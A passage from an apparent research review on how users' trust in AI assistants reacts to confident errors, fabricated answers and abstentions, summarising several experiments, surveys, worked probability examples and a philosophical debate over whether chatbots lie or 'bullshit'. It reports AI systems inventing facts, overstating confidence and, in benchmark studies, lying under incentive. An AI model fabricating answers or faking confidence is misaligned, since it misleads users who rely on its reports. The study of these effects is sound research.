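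Another experiment tested the explanation by showing the same videos to all 536 participants included in the analysis. In the videos, two men tapped answers on a tablet, one decisively and one hesitantly. Some participants believed that the men were doing the emotion task, and others that they were rating products. The confident man lost more support when his confidence was clearly about the task he had failed. After participants learned that both men had done badly at the emotion task, the share choosing him fell from 83% to 47% in the first group, but only from 77% to 63% in the second.

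A chatbot's written answer leaves little room for this kind of denial, because a claim like "His birthday is 10 September" is specific and a user can check it. Confidence also seems to be nearly as persuasive in writing as in person. In an experiment in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, confidence had similar effects when pairs of people communicated by computer and when they talked face to face, which suggests that people convey confidence mostly through words.

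An assistant's fluency and neat presentation may affect users more like a confident manner than a confident claim. If so, users could keep a good impression of the assistant even after an answer proves false. This is only an analogy, since Tenney and colleagues studied reactions to people.

### Betting on an AI that was confidently wrong

The betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the effect of confident errors from a simulated AI system. After each of their 60 bets, participants learned whether the system's answer was correct.

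The group that saw confident errors went through three stages:

1. For the first ten questions, the system's confidence was a useful guide. It was right about 70% of the time, with a stated confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong.
2. On the next five questions, it was always wrong but claimed to be 70% to 100% confident.
3. For the last 45 questions, it behaved as it had at the start.

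A control group that saw the normal behaviour throughout learned to bet more, staking an average of 7 cents. The group that saw five confident errors staked an average of 5 cents and judged the answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group. In a separate analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors, the estimated drop was 1.4 cents.

The control group's bets increased even though a system that is right 70% of the time gets about 18 of 60 questions wrong. The system's errors came with low confidence scores, so participants could often avoid losing money on them. Five confident errors raised the expected total only from 18 to about 21 or 22, so the false confidence is a more likely cause of the lower bets than the number of errors.

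The researchers then varied the number of confident errors, with these results:

| Confident errors | Estimated change in stake (cents) | Average stake up to question 40 | Average stake after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Later winnings (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 207 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 188 |
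| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 193 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 158 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 147 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 118 |

Winnings are counted from the 19th question onwards, when the run of errors was over or nearly over in every group. The drop in stakes after a single confident error was not statistically significant. Three errors produced a clear drop and five a larger one, but seven or nine did not reduce stakes any further.

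Participants were slow to regain their willingness to bet. In the group that saw five errors, the average stake was 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents after it, even though the system had returned to normal at question 16. They became better at telling when the system was right, improving from 86% correct to 90%, but they still risked less money on their judgments.

Nine errors reduced winnings much more than five did, although stakes were about the same. Participants who saw nine confident errors in a row may have started betting that the system was wrong and kept doing so after it had recovered. That would explain why they made so many incorrect judgments without lowering their stakes. It would also mean that average stakes understate how much trust they lost.

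Confident errors on one subject also reduced trust in the system's answers on another. In a further experiment, the system answered trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors in only one of the two. Stakes fell by an estimated 0.94 cents for that type of question and 0.53 cents for the other. The preschoolers described earlier, by contrast, doubted an ignorant speaker only on the subject she had shown ignorance of. The two studies are too different to compare directly, but the betting results suggest that a confident error about a birthday could make users doubt an assistant's other answers.

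### Too little confidence

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested underconfidence. After ten normal questions, another group saw five correct answers for which the system showed only 10% to 40% confidence. This group bet less than the control group, but the reduction was much smaller than the one caused by five confident errors.

The financial harm differed less between the two cases. After the 15th question, participants won about 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 cents after underconfident correct answers, and 4.0 cents after confident errors. A system that expresses too little confidence in its correct answers may therefore keep more of its users' trust but still lead them to make worse decisions.

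Pozzi and Mazzarella found no penalty for underconfidence. Participants rated the unconfident witness's credibility at 4.03 before learning that he was right and 4.10 afterwards. The bettors may have been less forgiving because a score that was too low could cost them money, while the mock jurors had nothing at stake.

The betting experiment cannot show how much trust an assistant loses by saying "I don't know", because the underconfident system still gave an answer, and participants learned a moment later that it was correct. An assistant that abstains gives no answer that could turn out to be right. The unconfident witnesses and advisers in the other studies also gave answers, so those results apply to hedged answers rather than abstentions.

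### What users report after hallucinations

Surveys of people who use AI in daily life suggest a milder reaction. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experiences with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one.

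Some of the 49% who reported no change may have had no false answer to react to, because only 68% of the users said they had come across a hallucination, while 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. The figure therefore does not show that half of users forgive fabrications they have discovered. The survey also recruited volunteers through a university's own channels, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for users in general.

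Trust can also stay unchanged because it was low from the start. One respondent had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and only six expressed unrestricted trust. People who already expect an assistant to invent things have less trust to lose when it does. Participants in the betting experiment, by contrast, had first seen ten answers with useful confidence scores, so the confident errors contradicted what they had just learned about the system.

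Some respondents apparently lost trust while filling in the questionnaire. They had not known about hallucinations until they saw its example, and one wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Others described becoming more critical over time. The 31% who reported a significant loss of trust therefore include both people reacting to a general warning and people who had caught ChatGPT in an error.

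The survey and the experiment may also conflict less than they seem to, because an average can hide large differences between people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 49% of bettors kept their stakes the same, 20% lowered them by one cent and 31% lowered them by four cents. The average drop would be 1.44 cents, almost exactly the 1.4 cents that Dhuliawala and colleagues estimated. A clear fall in the average is therefore compatible with about half of the participants not reacting at all.

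Other differences come from what the two methods measure. Survey respondents had to recall how much they used to trust ChatGPT and judge whether that had changed, while the bets recorded each decision as participants made it. But how much participants bet also reflects their confidence in their own judgment, so someone misled by five high confidence scores may bet less without thinking much worse of the system.

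The experiment also made errors unusually hard to ignore. They came one after another in a session averaging less than seven minutes, and participants learned of each one immediately, whereas many fabrications in everyday use go unnoticed. The system stated its confidence as a percentage, so a mismatch between confidence and accuracy was easy to see. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker when people use a system in short bursts with long gaps between them.

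Everyday users can also limit what they risk. Ryser and colleagues found that 11% of respondents consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted ChatGPT's information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. Someone like this could discover a fabrication, keep using ChatGPT for unimportant questions and truthfully report that their trust had not changed. In the betting experiment, participants lost money on any wrong judgment they had bet on, so they could reduce their risk only by betting less.

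## Abstentions and false answers compared in the same experiment

The bettors lost trust in a system that was confidently wrong, but that system always gave an answer. To find out whether abstaining reduces trust less than giving a false answer, researchers need to show people both and use the same measures for each. They have run several such experiments, mostly without telling participants which answers were false.

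### What a user should infer

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each reply should change a user's trust in an assistant's answers. Suppose a new assistant is equally likely to be an "abstainer" or a "guesser". Both kinds have good grounds for answering 80% of questions, and those answers are right 95% of the time. On the remaining 20%, the abstainer says it doesn't know, while the guesser makes up an answer and is right 10% of the time. Over 100 questions, they perform as follows:

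| Assistant | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Accuracy of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 76 | 4 | 20 | 95% |
| Guesser | 78 | 22 | 0 | 78% |

Guessing adds two right answers and 18 wrong ones.

Before seeing any replies, the user should expect the next answer to be right about 86% of the time. If each kind faced 100 questions, they would give 180 answers between them, and 154 of those would be right. An abstention raises the figure to 95%, because only the abstainer ever abstains. An exposed error suggests that the assistant is the guesser, which makes 22 errors for every 4 by the abstainer. Weighting the two kinds by their errors gives:

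P(next answer is right | exposed error) = (4 × 76 + 22 × 78) ÷ (4 × 80 + 22 × 100) ≈ 80%

The same method gives the chances of each outcome on the next question:

| What the user has seen | Chance that it is the abstainer | Right answer next | Wrong answer next | Abstention next | Accuracy if it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 77% | 13% | 10% | 86% |
| An abstention | 100% | 76% | 4% | 20% | 95% |
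| An exposed error | 15% | 78% | 19% | 3% | 80% |
| An answer the user has not checked | 44% | 77% | 14% | 9% | 85% |
| An answer confirmed as right | 49% | 77% | 13% | 10% | 85% |

The chance of a wrong answer to the next question falls from 13% to 4% after an abstention and rises to 19% after an exposed error, while the chance of a right answer hardly changes. An unchecked answer makes little difference, even if it is fabricated. A confirmed right answer doesn't help the user tell the two kinds of assistant apart either, because both give right answers about equally often.

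These results assume that the abstainer knows as much as the guesser, but a user may suspect that it knows less. If the abstainer had good grounds on only half of the questions, its answers would still be right 95% of the time, but an abstention would lower the chance of a right answer to the next question from 63% to 48%. Some models abstain far too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but declined 57% of the answerable questions.

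### How people rated each kind of reply

The 599 participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, all of them in the United States, each rated 18 replies from one of five versions of the assistant. Their average satisfaction with each kind of reply, out of 5, was as follows:

| Version of the assistant | Replies (true / false / abstention) | Satisfaction with true answers | Satisfaction with false answers | Satisfaction with abstentions |
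|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstained | 9 / 9 / 0 | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Abstained twice, no reason | 8 / 8 / 2 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Abstained twice, with a reason | 8 / 8 / 2 | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Abstained four times, no reason | 7 / 7 / 4 | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Abstained four times, with a reason | 7 / 7 / 4 | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every version that abstained, participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with abstentions. The gap between false answers and unexplained abstentions was about 1.8 points, more than twice the gap between true and false answers.

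The researchers designed the false answers to be believable. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a standard set of general questions for testing language models, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a true answer to each. The models then changed important details to make a false version of the same length. One question was whether lawyers in the United States can lie on a client's behalf. The true answer was no, and the false one was that they could exaggerate details if it helped the case. Each participant saw only one reply to each question, so nobody could compare the true and false versions.

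Participants rated true answers as more accurate than false ones, with averages of about 3.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people can find an answer more satisfying than an abstention even when they recognise it as less accurate. The averages support a weaker claim, because 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale. Many participants probably thought a given false answer might well be true, and some must have believed it, so perhaps few knowingly preferred a falsehood to an admission of ignorance.

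The instructions also made participants more alert to errors than ordinary users would be. Participants read that the study was about how well people can judge the accuracy of AI-generated text, and they rated each answer's accuracy as they went. But they had not chosen the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine has more reason to be grateful for an abstention.

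After the session, participants rated how much they agreed with general statements about AI systems that decline to answer. The statement that declining is more ethical than risking false information averaged 4.12 out of 5. The researchers list this item as reverse-coded, so 4.12 means strong agreement only if they calculated it before reversing the scale, which seems likely. "I would rather get some answer from AI systems than no answer at all" averaged 3.03. People may well approve of abstaining as a policy and still dislike it when they want an answer.

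### When giving a reason helps

Giving a reason for abstaining raised satisfaction with abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 when the assistant abstained twice. When it abstained four times, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to be statistically reliable. Even the highest-rated abstentions scored about a point below false answers.

The two reasons for abstaining, conflicting information and a lack of relevant information, were short and formulaic, and participants responded similarly to both. Participants who saw four abstentions read each reason twice, so the wording may have started to look like a stock excuse. The researchers did not test whether more specific reasons would have kept their effect.

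The choice of questions may also explain why abstentions scored so badly. Nahar and colleagues left out obscure and polarising topics, so the assistant abstained on questions that a competent source should be able to answer. It is hard to believe, for example, that an AI system could not find enough information on whether lawyers may lie. Adults respect an admission of ignorance when nobody could know the answer, but this experiment tested the kind of ignorance that counts most against a source. People might mind less if the assistant abstained when asked for an obscure person's birthday.

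Participants also rated how confident the assistant seemed in each reply, from 0% to 100%. Abstentions without a reason scored 27% to 29%, and adding a reason did not reliably raise the score. Giving a reason helped when abstentions were rare, perhaps by making the reply less abrupt, but this benefit did not come from making the assistant seem more confident.

### Why abstaining earned the assistant no credit

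According to the calculation, an abstention should make a user trust the assistant's other answers more. Participants showed no sign of this. They rated true and false answers as equally accurate whether or not the assistant sometimes abstained, and they did not think it was more confident in the answers it gave.

| Version of the assistant | Perceived accuracy of true answers | Perceived accuracy of false answers | Average satisfaction over all 18 replies | Overall rating of the assistant |
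|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstained | 3.98 | 3.06 | 3.38 | 3.35 |
| Abstained twice, no reason | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| Abstained twice, with a reason | 3.89 | 3.05 | 3.21 | 3.32 |
| Abstained four times, no reason | 3.92 | 3.11 | 2.91 | 3.21 |
| Abstained four times, with a reason | 3.91 | 3.16 | 2.98 | 3.22 |

Nahar and colleagues reported average satisfaction over all 18 replies for the version that never abstained and the version that gave a reason for its two abstentions. The averages for the other three versions can be calculated from the ratings of each kind of reply.

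The result is less damaging to abstention than it looks, because the abstaining versions were no more accurate. The researchers had replaced equal numbers of true and false answers with abstentions, so exactly half of the answers given were false in all five versions. Participants who gave the assistant no credit for abstaining were therefore right. The experiment shows that abstaining doesn't by itself make an assistant's answers seem more accurate, but it didn't test whether users would notice a real improvement.

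People who use an abstaining assistant for their own work may come to value its abstentions. *Learning from AVA* reports that one user of AVA, the assistant for policy research, contrasted it with general-purpose systems that "give you an answer even when they are not pretty sure". This user could compare AVA with other assistants, whereas participants in the experiment saw only one.

Abstaining did not significantly reduce overall ratings of the assistant either. The version that never abstained scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the other four (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28), which is compatible with no loss or a modest one. Average satisfaction over the session fell more clearly, by almost half a point when the assistant abstained four times without explanation.

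Average satisfaction would also fall if an assistant abstained only when it would otherwise have given a false answer. At these ratings, replacing a false answer with an unexplained abstention would lower satisfaction with that reply by about 1.8 points. This matters to developers because they train models on people's preferences between replies.

### People who want a definite answer

Participants differed in a way that the overall ratings don't show. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite knowledge over uncertainty, using six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They expected people with a strong need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with abstentions.

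That did not happen. Participants preferred answers to abstentions by between 1.9 and 2.0 points whether their need for closure was low, average or high. The difference appeared when they judged the assistant as a whole:

| Need for closure | Overall rating if the assistant never abstained | Average overall rating if it abstained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.06 | 3.30 | −0.24 (not significant) |
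| Average | 3.35 | 3.26 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| High | 3.64 | 3.23 | 0.41 (significant) |

People with a high need for closure (one standard deviation above average) clearly preferred the assistant that always answered. Those with a low need (one standard deviation below) may have preferred the one that sometimes abstained, though the evidence for this is weak. An average over all users can therefore make abstaining look harmless even when it lowers some users' trust in the assistant.

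Participants with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for participants with a low need. The people who most disliked an assistant that abstained were therefore slightly less able to spot the errors of one that didn't.

Giving a reason seemed to help participants with a high need for closure most. Their satisfaction across the three kinds of reply was 0.28 points higher in the versions that gave reasons. The increase was 0.17 for people with an average need and close to zero for those with a low need. However, the researchers found no reliable evidence that need for closure changed how much a reason improved the rating of the abstention itself.

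### What exposure might change

Because participants learned which answers were false only after finishing their ratings, the experiment cannot show how they would react to an exposed fabrication.

Jones, Wong and colleagues found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) that telling people the truth can change their behaviour a great deal. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular option. In the conversations meant to establish its record, a helpful assistant always argued for the right option and an unhelpful assistant always argued for the wrong one.

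| What participants learned after each conversation | Persuaded by the helpful assistant | Persuaded by the unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Participants who saw the correct answers soon stopped following the unhelpful assistant. Without that feedback, participants found it just as persuasive as the helpful one, since the difference between 38% and 48% was not reliable. Their reliance tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, while good performance did little to increase it.

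These assistants never abstained, so the results cannot show whether abstaining would have reduced trust less than an exposed error did. They do show that ratings of unexposed false answers are a poor guide to what happens after exposure. The unhelpful assistant was also wrong every time, which gave participants much stronger evidence against it than a single fabrication would.

Repeating the experiment by Nahar and colleagues with feedback might not settle the matter either. Unexplained abstentions already scored about 1.2 for satisfaction, and the lowest possible rating was 1. Even if every participant gave an exposed fabrication the lowest rating, it would score only about 0.2 points below an abstention. Overall ratings and later reliance could fall further, so they would better measure the damage to trust.

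### Systems that leave hard cases to the user

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) compared abstentions with false answers from a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Participants read 30 short phrases from shoppers describing what they wanted, and decided whether each was about a laptop or a jacket. A simulated system suggested a label.

Twenty of the phrases were clear, and the system always labelled them correctly. The other ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". On these, one version of the system gave the correct label, one abstained and one gave the wrong label. The 108 participants included in the analysis each used one version:

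| System's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Perceived competence (1–7) | Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstention | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong label | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Participants who had to decide for themselves were right 69% of the time, while those given a wrong label as a suggestion were right only 42% of the time. Yet they rated the system that gave the wrong suggestions just as competent and trustworthy as the others. More than half of them also said its suggestions had not influenced their decisions.

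As in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, abstaining did not noticeably lower people's opinion of the system. The classifier abstained on a third of the phrases, more often than any version of the assistant did. But each group had only about 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

The conditions also favoured the abstaining system. Participants could see that the phrases were ambiguous, and the researchers had told them in advance that the software sometimes reached no decision. When it abstained, participants could also complete the task themselves, whereas someone who asks an assistant for an unfamiliar fact usually cannot work out the answer alone.

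Papenmeier and colleagues do not mention telling participants whether the labels were correct. A third of the suggested labels were wrong, but participants had little chance of discovering this, and the wrong labels did not measurably reduce their trust in the system.

### Leaving false claims out of an answer

An assistant that knows only part of an answer can give that part and leave out the rest. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 employees of their own company, IBM. Participants imagined being journalists and read four ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. Human checkers judged an average of 43% of the factual claims in each biography to be false.

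Each participant saw the biographies in one of five forms. The first left the text unchanged, the second highlighted the false claims in orange, and the third highlighted the true claims in blue. The fourth replaced the false claims with the marker "[..]", and the fifth made them vague enough to no longer be wrong, for example by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s".

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. At the end, they rated their trusting beliefs about the AI and their intention to use it:

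| Treatment of the claims | Trusting beliefs (1–5) | Trusting intentions (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 2.26 | 3.15 | 78% |
| False claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.46 | 2.78 | 66% |
| True claims highlighted | 3.31 | 2.48 | 3.17 | 78% |
| False claims removed | 3.87 | 2.83 | 3.77 | 86% |
| False claims made vague | 3.87 | 2.90 | 3.78 | 90% |

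Removing the false claims or making them vague raised trusting beliefs by about 0.65 points compared with the unchanged text. Intentions to use the AI followed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants did not rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, perhaps because they knew too little about the people to notice what was missing.

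This is the most favourable result for abstention from an AI system, and the design helps explain it. Removing the false claims left an entirely true text, whereas the abstentions in Nahar and colleagues' experiment replaced both true and false answers. Participants could also check the biographies, because each linked to the person's Wikipedia page. Those who read the unchanged text opened the link 58% of the time, so some probably discovered that the AI had made things up. Even after the cuts, a biography gave the reader plenty of information, unlike a bare "I'm unable to answer that question."

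Some participants may thus have compared abstentions with fabrications they knew were false, but Do and Geyer did not control who discovered the fabrications or report trust separately for people who opened the link. Their averages may combine participants who noticed several false claims with others who believed them all.

The orange highlights come closer to deliberate exposure because they marked claims that were likely to be wrong. Trusting beliefs were 3.23 in that group, the same as for unmarked errors and well below the 3.87 when the AI left such claims out. Highlighting false claims while still showing them seems not to have increased trust in the AI. In an earlier study that Do and Geyer cite, users were confused about "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes". However, the highlights didn't prove that a claim was false, so participants may have remained unsure which claims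 were.

The experiment also gave the AI an advantage that real assistants lack. Human checkers had decided which claims were false, so the researchers removed exactly the right ones. A real assistant has to estimate this itself, and would sometimes delete true claims and keep false ones. Readers who then found an error in a text that seemed carefully filtered might be even more disappointed.

### The missing comparison

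A limited search of research on AI assistants found no experiment that compared abstentions with fabrications after telling users that the fabrications were false.

One customer service experiment came close to making this comparison. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025), 357 people dealt with a chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either acted on a wrong interpretation of the customer's request (a misunderstanding) or failed to interpret it at all (a non-understanding). A non-understanding resembles an abstention if the chatbot admits the problem. A misunderstanding resembles an exposed error because the customer can usually see that the reply doesn't fit.

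The researchers were mainly interested in how the chatbot could regain trust afterwards. Their abstract compares methods of repair but doesn't report whether either error reduced trust more than the other. The comparison would be imperfect anyway, because the chatbot failed to understand a refund request or misread it, rather than lacking a fact or inventing one.

The clearest comparison is Kushnir and Koenig's study of preschoolers, who would still learn from a speaker who had admitted ignorance but not from one who had been wrong. The children already knew what the familiar objects were called, so they could tell when the speaker named them wrongly. Their preference matches the prediction from the calculation with the abstainer and the guesser. However, the children didn't need to be told the names, so the speaker's ignorance did them no harm, whereas an assistant's user who gets no answer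 still has to find one.

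## Whether users see a fabrication as incompetence or dishonesty

If users think a false answer was a mistake, they see a competence violation, a breach of trust that comes from a lack of skill or knowledge. If they think the assistant made the answer up and passed it off as knowledge, they may instead see an integrity violation, which comes from dishonesty or disregard for accepted principles. Research on how people judge one another suggests that trust recovers more easily from a mistake than from a lie.

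### Why one lie outweighs one mistake

In 1979, the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed an explanation of how people judge character from single acts, which Kim and colleagues later applied to trust. People assume that a skilled person can fail, perhaps through bad luck or lack of effort, but that an unskilled person cannot succeed at a hard task. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of competence and one failure as weak evidence against it.

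When people judge integrity, unlike competence, they give a single dishonest act more weight than a single honest one. They assume that an honest person doesn't lie in any situation, while a dishonest person lies or tells the truth depending on the incentives and the risk of being caught. For example, people still see an employee who embezzled once as an embezzler, even after years without another theft.

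Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a competent person succeeds at a hard task 60% of the time and an incompetent one 2% of the time. Suppose also that, given the opportunity, an honest person lies 1% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds should reach these conclusions:

| What the observer sees | Chance that the person is competent | Chance that the person is honest |
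|---|---|---|
| One success | 97% | – |
| One failure | 29% | – |
| One failure, then one success | 92% | – |
| One honest act | – | 59% |
| One lie | – | 3% |
| One lie, then one honest act | – | 5% |

One success more than makes up for a failure, but after a lie, an observer needs to see ten honest acts in a row to return to even odds.

An assistant that abstains fails to answer but acts honestly. Both are weak evidence about the assistant, so an abstention should change a user's opinion only a little, and a few good answers should repair any damage. This fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that abstaining did not significantly change overall ratings. A user who sees a fabrication as only a failure should also recover trust fairly easily, but one who sees it as a lie should stay suspicious through many correct answers.

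The theory may fit assistants less well than people. Observers excuse a skilled person's failure because anyone can be tired or careless, but users have no reason to think that software was either. If the question was easy, even one failure is strong evidence of incompetence.

### Harm by mistake and harm by choice

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trust recovers differently when a partner causes harm by mistake or by choice. On a computer, 44 students carried out two simulated military missions with a partner that led the way and warned of explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. It avoided one explosive, but later another went off a few metres ahead.

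In one mission, the partner then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence (concern for their interests) and integrity three times:

| Explanation | Quality (rated 1–5) | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
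|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of the partner's benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels when it blamed an error. When it said it had made a choice, its integrity rating barely moved and its benevolence rating fell further. The pattern was the same for the human and the robot, but both were on-screen characters, which may have hidden differences between them.

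The results support only part of the prediction. Ability ratings fell the most after the explosion, and after the error explanation they were still a full point below their starting level. The students did not treat the one failure as weak evidence, perhaps because they had seen only one success and the failure could have been deadly in a real mission. They gave their last ratings before learning whether the partner's next instruction was good, so the experiment cannot show how quickly a success would have restored their trust.

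Only the partner that blamed its sensor said "I failed to advise you correctly", which made its explanation partly an apology. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot with the sensor built in.

The choice was not a lie either, since the partner openly admitted putting speed before safety. A comparable assistant would admit that it guessed because it preferred giving some answer to giving none. Students liked the partner less after the choice explanation but were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

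### When people call a false statement a lie

Dishonesty usually implies that the speaker knew the statement was false. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) lists three typical features of a lie: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. In earlier research it cites, whether people called a statement a lie depended most on what the speaker believed and least on whether the statement was actually false.

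Kneer tested whether people apply the same concept to machines. In an online experiment, 333 people in the United States read about Ken, a hotel receptionist described to some as an experienced employee and to others as an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel.

When the manager was in her office, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. In another version, she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true. Even then, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

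People are therefore willing to call a machine a liar when they know what it "thinks". Kneer's story included that information, but someone using a real assistant sees only the answer.

Researchers who test models for honesty have to infer what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is intended to make the listener accept it. The test counts something as a belief only if the model expresses it consistently. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 did not lie about Kalai's birthday, since its three different answers suggest it had no belief to contradict. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also separates lying from hallucination, and limits lying to cases where the model knows the true answer but has an instruction or incentive to give a false one.

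By these definitions, an assistant that invents an answer because it lacks the knowledge is not lying, but users cannot easily tell the difference. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the unhelpful assistant had instructions to argue for wrong answers, which is much closer to lying than ordinary fabrication is. Without feedback, it was still as persuasive as the helpful assistant.

### The argument that chatbots "bullshit"

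A false answer can also come from a speaker who doesn't care what the truth is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying, because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

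Some philosophers argue that chatbots bullshit in this sense. The basic process by which a language model predicts the next word doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true. Many of its sentences are true because the training text contains many true sentences, but the same process also produces the false ones. On this view, "hallucination" is a misleading term because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. A lucky guess is also no better than a fabrication on this view, because the process checks neither for truth.

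Supporters of this argument distinguish two kinds of bullshit. "Soft" bullshit requires only a lack of concern for the truth, so even a system without a mind can produce it. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. A chatbot could produce hard bullshit if its design counts as a kind of intention, since developers build it to sound like someone who means what they say.

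Fisher broadly accepts the comparison but sees two problems. Indifference may be a state of mind, in which case a mindless system cannot be indifferent to anything. A system without intentions also may not be able to "say" anything, just as the wind doesn't say "shhh" when it blows through trees. Fisher proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind: a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a claim that it has not assessed for truth.

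By that definition, chatbots can bullshit but do not have to. In October 2023, Fisher gave ChatGPT a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it described the event in detail, including laughing onlookers. In November, it responded to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two replies are weak evidence of that, because chatbots choose partly at random between likely words, but they show that the same product can fabricate at one time and abstain at another.

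Other critics object to the word "bullshit". Osler's *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarises a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that the word attributes human qualities to software just as "hallucination" does. They accept metaphors but consider "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt. Routledge's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* calls for terms that identify specific kinds of faulty output instead of a blanket moral judgment.

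### Whether an integrity judgment requires intent

Calling a statement a lie normally implies intent to deceive, but a person can judge that a source lacks integrity without assuming such intent. Integrity means keeping to principles, including not stating things as fact without good grounds. A surveyor who approves a house without visiting it violates that principle, even if they do not mean to deceive anyone and the house turns out to be sound. Users can judge an assistant the same way without deciding whether it has a mind.

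The asymmetry between honest and dishonest acts could then apply to fabrications even when the assistant has no intent to deceive. A source that never makes things up will still be wrong sometimes, so an ordinary error is weak evidence of which kind of source it is. An obvious invention is much stronger evidence, because only a source that makes things up would produce it. In the earlier calculation with the abstainer and the guesser, an exposed error left a 15% chance that the assistant was the abstainer. If the user could tell that the assistant had invented the answer, and the abstainer never invented anything, that chance would fall to zero.

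Fabrication is also arguably incompetence, because recognising the limits of one's knowledge is a skill, and an assistant that cannot tell a remembered date from a plausible one lacks it. If so, a better model might solve the problem, whereas a person who doesn't care about the truth would need to change their values. Either way, the user may be given another fabrication.

The evidence is mixed on how much intent matters when people judge machines. Kox and colleagues cite experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues in which people judged humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by the results. In Kox and colleagues' own study, participants seemed to judge the robot by its apparent intentions, just as they judged the human.

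Users may also attribute the intent to someone other than the assistant. If they think a company designed the assistant to answer every question, even with a fabrication, they can excuse the assistant but still distrust the company, and therefore distrust the assistant's next answer.

### How users describe fabrications

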